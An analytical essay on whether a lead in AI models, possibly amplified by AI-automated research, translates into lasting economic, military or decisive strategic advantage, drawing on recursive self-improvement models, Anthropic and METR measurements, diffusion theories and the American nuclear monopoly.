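In January 2025, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that such feedback might turn a temporary American lead over China into a "durable advantage". He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they could use it to build still better AI.

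Amodei presented this as a possibility and said it was unclear whether the American monopoly would last. A follower that reaches the same level six months later can also use its own models for research, so the leader needs some further advantage to stay ahead for good, which for Amodei was chips.

### What six months is worth

Suppose the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, six months later. The lag stays constant, but the gap in ability depends on how fast both are improving. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, the leader's model can do tasks 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 times as long as the follower's. If it doubles every two months, the leader's model can do tasks 2^(6/2) = 8 times as long.

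When progress feeds on itself, the doubling time keeps shrinking. A simple model makes the growth rate proportional to ability *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × *A* = *A*²

The solution is *A* = 1/(*T* − *t*), which grows without limit as the time *t* approaches a date *T*. A follower that is *L* months behind has ability 1/(*T* − *t* + *L*), so the leader's ability is greater by a factor of

1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*)

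With a six-month lag, this gives:

| Months until the limit date *T* | Leader's ability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 |

No real system can become infinitely capable, so the equation must fail at some point before *T*. It still shows how a lead that looked minor for years could become large within months.

Gan models a less extreme case. It starts when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends 18 months later, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, research is ten times as fast for the same compute. The first half of Gan's capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. A follower that stayed six months behind would trail by about 6% of the scale at the start and by more than half of it at the end. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario, and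 nobody has observed anything like its last three months.

In all these examples, the window for any one application is still six months, though the leader crosses many more thresholds in that time. The lag itself grows only if the leader moves through each level of ability faster than the follower later does.

### How strong the feedback has to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI progress would accelerate without more staff or chips. In their model, better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute, and that model helps find further improvements. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress accelerates by itself only if the more capable model's extra help outweighs this added difficulty.

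Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds one:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

The first, *r*, is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The last, *c*, is how strongly a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index responds to efficiency. They estimate it at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The remaining one, *e*, is the proportional gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. It would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

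To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to a compounded gain of 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

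The true gain over that period may have been even smaller. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, which was probably about 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That gap would reduce the gain to 7% per point. But an average over more than a year can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to help research more as models improve.

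The 15% threshold is no more certain. It relies on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but that estimate covers only pretraining. Another estimate they cite, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, covers all of training and puts the improvement at tenfold a year. Using that figure would raise *r* to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the feedback might already be strong enough.

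Recent growth in research effort, however, suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort is producing less progress, so *r* is lower and the threshold is higher. With estimates this uncertain, the calculation is more useful for identifying which numbers developers should publish than for determining whether an acceleration has begun.

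### Experiments, chips and human reviewers

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If AI agents propose ten times as many experiments but the company has no more chips, most of them will have to wait. Better judgement about which experiments to run could make up for some of the shortage, but attempts to measure how much have been inconclusive.

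People can slow research down too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the steps you don't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If writing code takes half the time on a project and reviewing it takes the other half, a model that writes code instantly only doubles the overall speed.

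AI may also improve only some parts of model training. Suppose two processes each use half of training compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that process, training would still need half as much compute as before, and progress would then stall until someone improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with new model designs. A leader could therefore get a burst of rapid progress that soon runs out.

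A shortage of chips would favour whichever country has more of them. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so a country with 16 times as much research compute as its rival would advance four times as fast if their models were equally good. The United States has roughly that advantage over China in total AI compute, which supports Amodei's emphasis on chips.

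Diffusion limits how much a lead grows. In the earlier example, where a follower closes part of the gap each month by copying, doubling the leader's speed lengthened the lag by only a month. The follower may also be able to rent the leader's coding agent for its own research.

### What Anthropic and METR measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's engineers were merging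 about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic applied the scale to its Slack messages and other internal records and found that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

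Anthropic acknowledged that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also measures how people and AI divide the work, not how fast the work goes. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks and barely affect the next model's release date if other tasks were holding up the release. In a system card published the same month, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

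METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, then tried to measure the pace directly. Anthropic gave it access to staff, computing figures and the results of unreleased models between 12 August and 29 October. METR used Anthropic's own benchmark index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress over the previous 18 months. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and found that growth in compute did not explain the speed-up. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

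Staff gave much higher estimates, and some said in informal Slack polls in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. This difference would be expected if AI speeds up individual tasks while experiments and reviews still take time. METR also found that researchers used Claude mainly as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

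METR's figure may be too high. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which AI tends to learn fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot check much of the analysis, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

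### Whether the lead has grown

If Anthropic sped up and its followers did not, its lead over them should have lengthened. A follower that was six months behind in October 2025 and kept to the old pace would, by October 2026, have reached the level the leader would have reached in April 2026 at that pace. A leader moving 1.9 times as fast would have passed that level around the start of January 2026. The lag would have grown from six months to almost nine, and the capability gap would have nearly tripled.

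In January 2025, Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. China's lag in late 2026 is around six to eight months, so it doesn't seem to have grown, though these estimates are too rough to rule out a change of a month or two. American developers could also have sped up without widening the gap if Chinese developers sped up too, either by copying American methods or by using AI in their own research.

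Among American developers, there is even less sign that a lead makes itself larger. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their models heavily in research, so that advantage doesn't put either company ahead of the other. The leading developer also changed repeatedly during the year in which METR found Anthropic speeding up.

### Keeping the best model in-house

A leader could try to widen the gap by using its best model only for its own research. This would free the chips that serve customers and stop rivals from renting or distilling the model.

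Moving chips to research would, by itself, raise the pace of progress less than proportionally. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, any compute a developer moves into research must come from customer services or safety work. In Gan's scenario, half of a developer's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Moving the customers' whole share to research would almost double the research compute, but under the square-root rule it would raise the pace by only 38%. Six months at that pace would bring a little over two extra months of progress, ignoring any feedback.

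Six months without sales would cost Anthropic about $40 billion at its October run rate. It would need money from investors to meet its computing commitments, and they might provide it, since Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers already rely more on outside investment than on revenue. But revenue helps pay for the next chips, and this economic feedback already operates whether or not AI can automate research. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a developer that gave up its customers and could no longer buy chips would lose its advantage in research compute over a previously equal rival in about five and a half months.

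Secrecy could extend the lead more than the extra chips would. In the earlier follower example, a leader that moved 38% faster would eventually lengthen the follower's six-month lag by only about two weeks, because the follower would copy more. If the leader could halve the rate of diffusion instead, the lag would eventually double to 12 months. Withholding the model might not slow diffusion that much, since ideas also spread in other ways.

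A cheaper compromise is to delay the release and keep selling older models, as Anthropic did for six weeks with Mythos Preview. Its researchers got the model first, and the company kept most of its income. A longer delay becomes expensive if a rival starts selling a better model than the leader's older ones. First place among American developers changes often, so a company that held back its best model for six months would probably lose many customers to an American competitor. Chinese developers could then distill the competitor's model instead.

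## From better models to national economic and military strength

The country with the best AI models may not be the one whose firms and armed forces use them most. American developers lead in models, but the United States ranks 24th in AI adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. These adoption figures come from Stanford's AI Index, as cited by The Cipher Brief, a national security publication.

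Firms in many other countries can rent American models as easily as American firms can, and putting a model to use takes more work than renting it. A manufacturer that wants an AI system to handle its orders has to clean up its records, connect the system to its old software, retrain its staff and decide who answers for mistakes. It has to do all of this even if the best developer is in the same country.

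Suppose the leading country's model makes workers 20% more productive at firms that use it, and the follower's slightly older model makes them 15% more productive. If firms employing 22% of the leading country's workers use its model, national productivity rises by 4.4%. If firms employing 40% of the follower's workers use the older model, the follower's productivity rises by 6%. With the leader's share at 22%, the follower gains more as long as its own share is above about 29%.

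### Leading sectors and widespread use

Political scientists disagree about how new technologies have made countries powerful. In the older view, a country rises by dominating the most important new industry of its time, which brings it monopoly profits and exports that rivals can't match. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that believes this about AI will concentrate on keeping the best models and chips from its rivals.

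Jeffrey Ding rejects this view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the biggest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well with other inventions. In his account, the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy pulls ahead, even if another country invented it. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate the argument with Ding in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

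One of Ding's main examples is the second industrial revolution, in the late 19th century. The United States became the leading economy, although on the leading-sector view it should have been Germany, which had star scientists and dominated the chemical industry. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts. When a factory cuts every part to the same size, workers can assemble a product without filing each piece to fit. American gunmakers' methods also suited sewing machines, bicycles and later cars, so productivity rose in one industry after another. Even in chemicals, American firms did more than German firms to spread the basic processes across other industries.

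Ding thinks the United States managed this because it trained many ordinary engineers, while Germany's strength lay in its best scientists. He calls the schools and courses that produce such engineers "skill infrastructure". In Britain's earlier industrial revolution, this included evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and for computers it meant computer science degrees. He also tests the idea on computerisation in a larger group of countries.

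Japan is Ding's example of a challenger that failed. Its firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy, which then had a productivity boom in the 1990s. David Kang objects that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States whatever it did with computers. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65%. That makes Japan a serious challenger, but Kang's objection is still partly right, because a country with a much smaller population has to be far more productive per person to match the larger country's economy.

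Two other objections matter more for AI. Drezner points out that it is hard to predict which technologies will become general-purpose, and that the gains may take decades, longer than politicians plan for. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding doesn't specify which institutions spread a technology well, so there is a risk of judging institutions good just because the technology spread. Ding concedes that these institutions took a different form in each industrial revolution. He also has only a handful of cases, and countries differ in many ways besides their engineering schools.

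Ding's argument nevertheless fits the present scale of the AI industry better than the leading-sector view. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which was only about a third of one percent of American GDP for the quarter. Even a monopoly on that business would not make a country dominant. If AI changes the balance of economic power soon, most of the change will have to come from the firms that use it.

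### American firms

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of American firms, about 18% used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, a rise of half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031. Adoption would rise by only three and a half points in seven months, the average lead of American models over Chinese ones.

These figures probably understate the change. A firm counts as one adopter whether one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot or agents write all its software. Most of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers, so use within firms is growing much faster than the number of firms using AI. Adoption may also speed up as firms copy each other, a pattern described by Bass's diffusion model.

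Ding concluded in his book that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI, because it had more software engineers across its economy and its firms used more information technology. The US ranking of 24th in Stanford's list doesn't refute him. The top countries include small, rich states that could not challenge the United States however much they used AI, and the ranking appears to count people, while Ding is mainly interested in firms.

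### China's "AI Plus" programme

The Chinese government's main aim in AI is adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" initiative, which sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries, rather than to build a system that matches humans at everything. He said they focus particularly on physical products. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO have been testing such robots on their assembly lines. American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to manufacture robots on the same scale.

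*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that cheap open-weight models give China two advantages that reinforce each other. One is that developers improve each other's models. By the end of 2025, they had published more than 100,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Low prices also help. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both had the same score on Artificial Analysis' index.

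The other advantage comes from factories. A factory might adapt a small open-weight model to spot faulty parts, then improve it with pictures from cameras that record thousands of parts a day. The improved model could then do harder inspections, which would produce more useful pictures. None of this requires the most advanced chips, so American export controls do little to prevent it. Luong argues that a country with China's manufacturing base could repeat this process in so many places that it would gain a lasting advantage, even if its best models stayed behind.

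Luong's example of the process is a factory in Guangdong, where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. The saving is modest and doesn't show that the factory's data improved anyone else's model. Pictures of one company's circuit boards may be of little use to a shoe manufacturer. Luong also quotes a co-founder of Z.ai who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Qian adds that Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data and that China's industry for producing specialised training data is at a very early stage.

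Open-weight models also help China's competitors. Airbnb, an American company, uses Qwen for customer service because it is cheap and good enough. American firms can't acquire a dense network of factories and suppliers as easily as they can download a model. If China does gain an advantage here, it will come more from its manufacturing than from its models.

Qian argues more broadly that Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole picture. Both mistakes are easy to make with AI Plus. Government targets show that China wants its firms to use AI, and download counts show that developers like Chinese models, but neither shows how much of China's industry has become more productive. Local subsidies can also pay for capacity that nobody needs. Luong reports that data centres in several subsidised regions were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity.

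### Horowitz's theory of military innovation

Economic strength can become military strength, though this has sometimes taken a long time. The think tank CNAS (2021) notes that in 1790 China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe's share was 62% and China's was 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land.

In the shorter run, an armed force can be first with an innovation and still gain little from it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with his adoption-capacity theory. As FPRI's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises it, a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. Rich countries benefit most when money is the main obstacle, but when it is organisational change, a newer or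 more flexible force may do better than a powerful one with much to unlearn.

Horowitz applies the theory to big-gun battleships, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide terrorism. Carriers are the most instructive case for a technological leader because they required a lot of money and a new way of fighting. Britain had the early lead, with the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. But that same year the government moved the navy's aircraft and airmen into the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not regain full control of them until 1939. Many British admirals still expected battleships to decide the next war, with aircraft helping to find and slow the enemy.

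The American and Japanese navies reorganised more thoroughly. From 1926, American law required the captain of a carrier to be a qualified airman, which gave ambitious officers a reason to learn to fly. Japan learned to combine the aircraft of several carriers in one attack, and used six carriers together against Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

Three days later, Japanese aircraft sank the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battle cruiser *Repulse*, which Britain had sent to deter Japan. FPRI's *Embattled Superpowers* (2015) explains that the navy could spare no carrier to protect them and that the air force had too few modern aircraft in the region. Japan went on to take Singapore. This defeat only partly supports Horowitz, since Britain was also fighting Germany and Italy, and the aircraft that sank the ships flew from land bases. Britain's loss of its early lead in carriers over the previous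 twenty years is better evidence.

The theory's weak point is that organisational capacity is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a sign of how rigid they were, and critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argue that he should have used their size. There is no agreed measure of armies' capacity to adopt AI either, so it is tempting to wait for the result and then conclude that the winner was more adaptable.

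Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to the combustion engine and electricity because it can improve many different weapons and activities. The money and organisational change required therefore depend on the use. An intelligence agency can give its analysts a translation tool without changing much else, but an army that wants a few soldiers to command hundreds of drones needs new units, new training and new rules about who may open fire. Since developers sell or give away capable models, cost should exclude fewer countries than it did with aircraft carriers, at least for uses that need no expensive hardware, and organisation should matter more to the outcome.

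### A lead of months and forces that take years

The Cipher Brief calls the American lead in models "effectively meaningless" from a military standpoint, because armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield. It gives no data on how many years, and slow adoption alone doesn't support the conclusion. If both countries take three years to put a new model to use, the one that got it seven months earlier will also have it in the field seven months earlier. The trouble starts when one of them is slower. As with commercial products, the leader gains any extra time the follower takes and loses any extra time it takes itself. With a seven-month lead in models, this gives:

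| Time the leader's forces need | Time the follower's forces need | Who fields it first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | Leader, by 7 months |
| 3 years | 2 years | Follower, by 5 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | Leader, by 7 months |
| 1 month | 1 year | Leader, by 18 months |

A one-year difference in how fast two forces adopt AI therefore outweighs the whole American lead. An army that takes three years to field a model will also be using one that is three years out of date, unless it can replace the model without redesigning everything around it.

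The American military is trying to make such replacements routine. In a strategy signed on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, reports that the Pentagon now wants to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If it succeeds, most of the American lead in models would carry over to military uses that need only new software.

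The Pentagon's experience with Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 shows why that will be difficult. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, and it won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The two sides later fell out because Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The government thus put its access to one of the best developers in doubt for reasons unrelated to the quality of the models.

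Many uses also require hardware that works without a connection, because an enemy will try to jam or cut communications. The Cipher Brief notes that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or equipment in the field. A ship or a forward base has far less computing power than a data centre and may be able to run only a smaller model. In that case, the lead that matters is in small models, where Chinese developers are strong. In March 2026 the US Army announced Project ARIA, which aims to develop AI that works when communications fail, but it is still at an early stage.

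Military adoption of AI also depends on personnel. The Army trains some of its officers in machine learning and in December 2025 created a separate career path for AI specialists. However, Dotterrer, who went through the training himself, cites findings that its graduates had worse promotion prospects than other officers because they missed the assignments that promotion boards look for. In the 1920s, by contrast, the US Navy protected its airmen's promotion prospects.

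China may find it easier to put commercial models to military use. Its government can direct civilian companies to work with the armed forces, and The Cipher Brief cites an analysis that the Chinese military is using DeepSeek's models to modernise its medical services. But medical systems are very different from weapons, and ordering companies to cooperate doesn't guarantee that officers will trust or understand what they receive. Anthropic's models were running on classified American networks well before the disputes of 2026, so The Cipher Brief goes too far when it says that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow" while the United States has to pass a law first.

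### Faster routes into use

Some military uses don't require years of reorganisation. Cyber units can use a better model to search for software flaws on the day they get it, so even a lead of a few months may matter. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that intelligence and planning staff already work with AI, largely through software from companies such as Palantir, and that using it in combat units was the harder problem. The argument that months don't matter is therefore much stronger for drone swarms than for software that runs in an office.

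War also shortens the delay. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* cites Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example of how a crisis can suddenly speed up military change. Ukrainian forces have since put AI into drones and adapted it during the fighting. A country at peace has less reason to accept the mistakes that come with moving so fast, but it may not have time to catch up once a war starts.

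AI might also speed up its own adoption. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI, unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, could spread without decades spent training workers, because it can replace them. A coding agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's old systems, whereas factories needed workers to rewire them for electricity. If a shortage of skilled labour is what holds adoption back, the country with the best agents would also adopt AI fastest, and a lead in models would matter more than Ding's history suggests.

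This would remove only some of the delay. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, lists what military AI needs before anyone will trust it in operations, including clean data, secure systems, clear authority and a person accountable for the result. An agent can help clean data, but it can't decide who is accountable for a mistaken strike. The slow growth in the Census figures also suggests that good coding agents have not yet made adoption easy for most firms, though many may not have tried them.

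### Signs that a model lead has become a national one

Comparing productivity growth in the United States, Germany and China would help show whether a lead in models brings economic advantage. Comparing only American and Chinese productivity levels would not, because American productivity was higher before these models existed. German firms can rent the leading American models at the same time as American firms, while OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China. If access to the best models is the deciding factor, productivity in industries that use AI heavily should grow faster in both the United States and Germany than in China. If it does so only in the United States, the cause is more likely to be skills and organisation, as Ding would expect. If Chinese industries keep up while using weaker models, the lead in models has brought little economic advantage.

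The lead's effect on productivity might not be visible for years. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity did not boom until the 1990s. Weak figures in 2026 or 2027 would therefore not prove that the lead was worthless.

Armed forces could find out sooner by recording how many days pass between a model's release and its use by ordinary units, including those without a cloud connection. They could also run exercises in which some units have the newest model and others have one seven months older. If the units with the newer model won more often, the lead would have military value until rival forces had something as good. If both did about equally well, seven months of progress would have made little difference to the fighting.

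## Whether a lead can become decisive

A country can't use a seven-month lead in AI to conquer anyone if its armed forces need three years to adopt a new model. Some people still expect that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human in almost every field) will win a lasting victory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage".

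Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means an advantage large enough to dominate the whole world. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing seldom use the term. Amodei, for example, has written of "robust military superiority", which is a lesser advantage. The United States has had that over most countries for decades and still can't make all of them do what it wants.

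A lead can become decisive only if it is large enough to matter in a conflict and gives the leader a capability that defeats its rivals' defences. The leader also needs enough time to build and use that capability, and must be willing to do so. If any of these conditions fails, the leader may be rich and powerful, but its rivals stay independent.

### Bostrom's comparison of lag and takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the lag between leading projects with the length of the "takeoff", the time AI takes to go from human-level ability to superintelligence. To see how long lags usually are, he looks at six technologies the United States and the Soviet Union competed over. The second country was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. It was four months behind with satellites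 and intercontinental missiles, and one month behind with human spaceflight.

If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project with even a one-month lead will finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none is likely to gain a decisive lead. Bostrom thinks a takeoff of intermediate length could have either outcome.

Bostrom gives the example of a takeoff that lasts a year, with a follower six months behind the leader. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the leader's AI. The AI then does most of this work and becomes superintelligent three months later. At that point the follower is six months into its own takeoff, and its AI is still three months from doing most of the work. Bostrom thinks the leader could then disable the follower's project and make its lead permanent.

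The example depends on AI research speeding up sharply near the end, but the evidence so far is of a much milder acceleration. It also assumes that a superintelligent AI could disable a rival's project within the six months before that project produced one too.

Bostrom adds that imitation may stop helping a follower that falls too far behind, just as a cyclist who drops back too far loses the shelter of the riders in front. Gan's model leaves out this effect, so the lag in the earlier example could never exceed eight months. If the leader's methods became so unfamiliar that copying closed only a third as much of the gap each month, the limit would rise to two years.

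### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to transform the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's forecast and still put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more.

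Drawing on military history, he claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. A single new warship could sometimes have sunk an entire fleet of the type it replaced. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be.

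A project could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. It would need more secrets than any other single project, but would not have to discover more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo thought this was feasible because investors could support a company for years without sales, and because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research.

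One of his figures is wrong. He describes a leader whose one-year lead shrinks to six months, and says those six months would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, they would be like 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for six months to match the 30 years his argument requires.

Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious mistake in his argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with one measured in time. Suppose a follower makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which is a three-year lead. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the follower can make 300 discoveries in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need 3,000 such discoveries.

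A leader that made most of the world's discoveries might still manage this. But if 90% of its progress comes from public research, its followers speed up almost as much as it does, and its lead in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still considered a decisive advantage possible. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to gain such an advantage.

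### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage while it was the only country with the bomb, or been able to get one.

The United States had the atomic bomb first, but it had only nine bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in the middle of 1948. In May 1949, a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

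The atomic monopoly brought the United States some benefits. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, and it let the United States offer Western Europe some protection while cutting its forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million. But the monopoly did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, although none could carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by flying in food and coal.

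American leaders were also unwilling to use the monopoly fully. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb, but President Truman would not even let the armed forces take custody of the bombs during the Berlin crisis. In 1946 his government had offered to give up the monopoly through the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union's opponents could have outvoted it.

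The Americans also did not know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought the Soviets would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953, and a government that expects to have four more years has little reason to hurry.

The American advantage in numbers lasted long after 1949. In 1955 the United States had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but it could no longer attack without risking its own or its allies' cities. The Soviet Union had enough bombs to deter an attack without matching the American arsenal.

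AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that could make a lead either less or more decisive. Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design from the American project, but the Soviet Union still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it at once on existing chips. On the other hand, a leader can copy its model thousands of times in a day, whereas the United States took years to accumulate bombs. If AI let a leader disable its rivals without killing millions of people, the leader might also be more willing to use its advantage than Truman was.

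### How large the gap would have to be

Nuclear weapons had a clear capability threshold, since a country either had a working bomb or did not. AI may have no such threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine numbered levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little advantage over one at level 29. In that case, a country's advantage depends on how many levels it is ahead of its rivals, not on whether it is the first to build a particular model.

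At the recent pace of progress, a seven-month lead is slightly less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It is hard to see how a country with GPT-5.5 could have dominated one with GPT-5. Seven months would bring far more progress during a takeoff like the one in Bostrom's example.

A leader would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that this might require a swift and very large lead in AI. But they think AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by helping a country find hidden submarines and missiles, or by directing swarms of autonomous weapons against the bases and communications that a rival needs to retaliate.

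An attacker has to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear warheads. Suppose the rival has 200 and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average ten will survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 is about one in 30,000. Even at 99% each, the chance is only 13%. These figures treat each warhead as independent, but real successes and failures would come in groups, because the missiles on a submarine would survive or be destroyed together.

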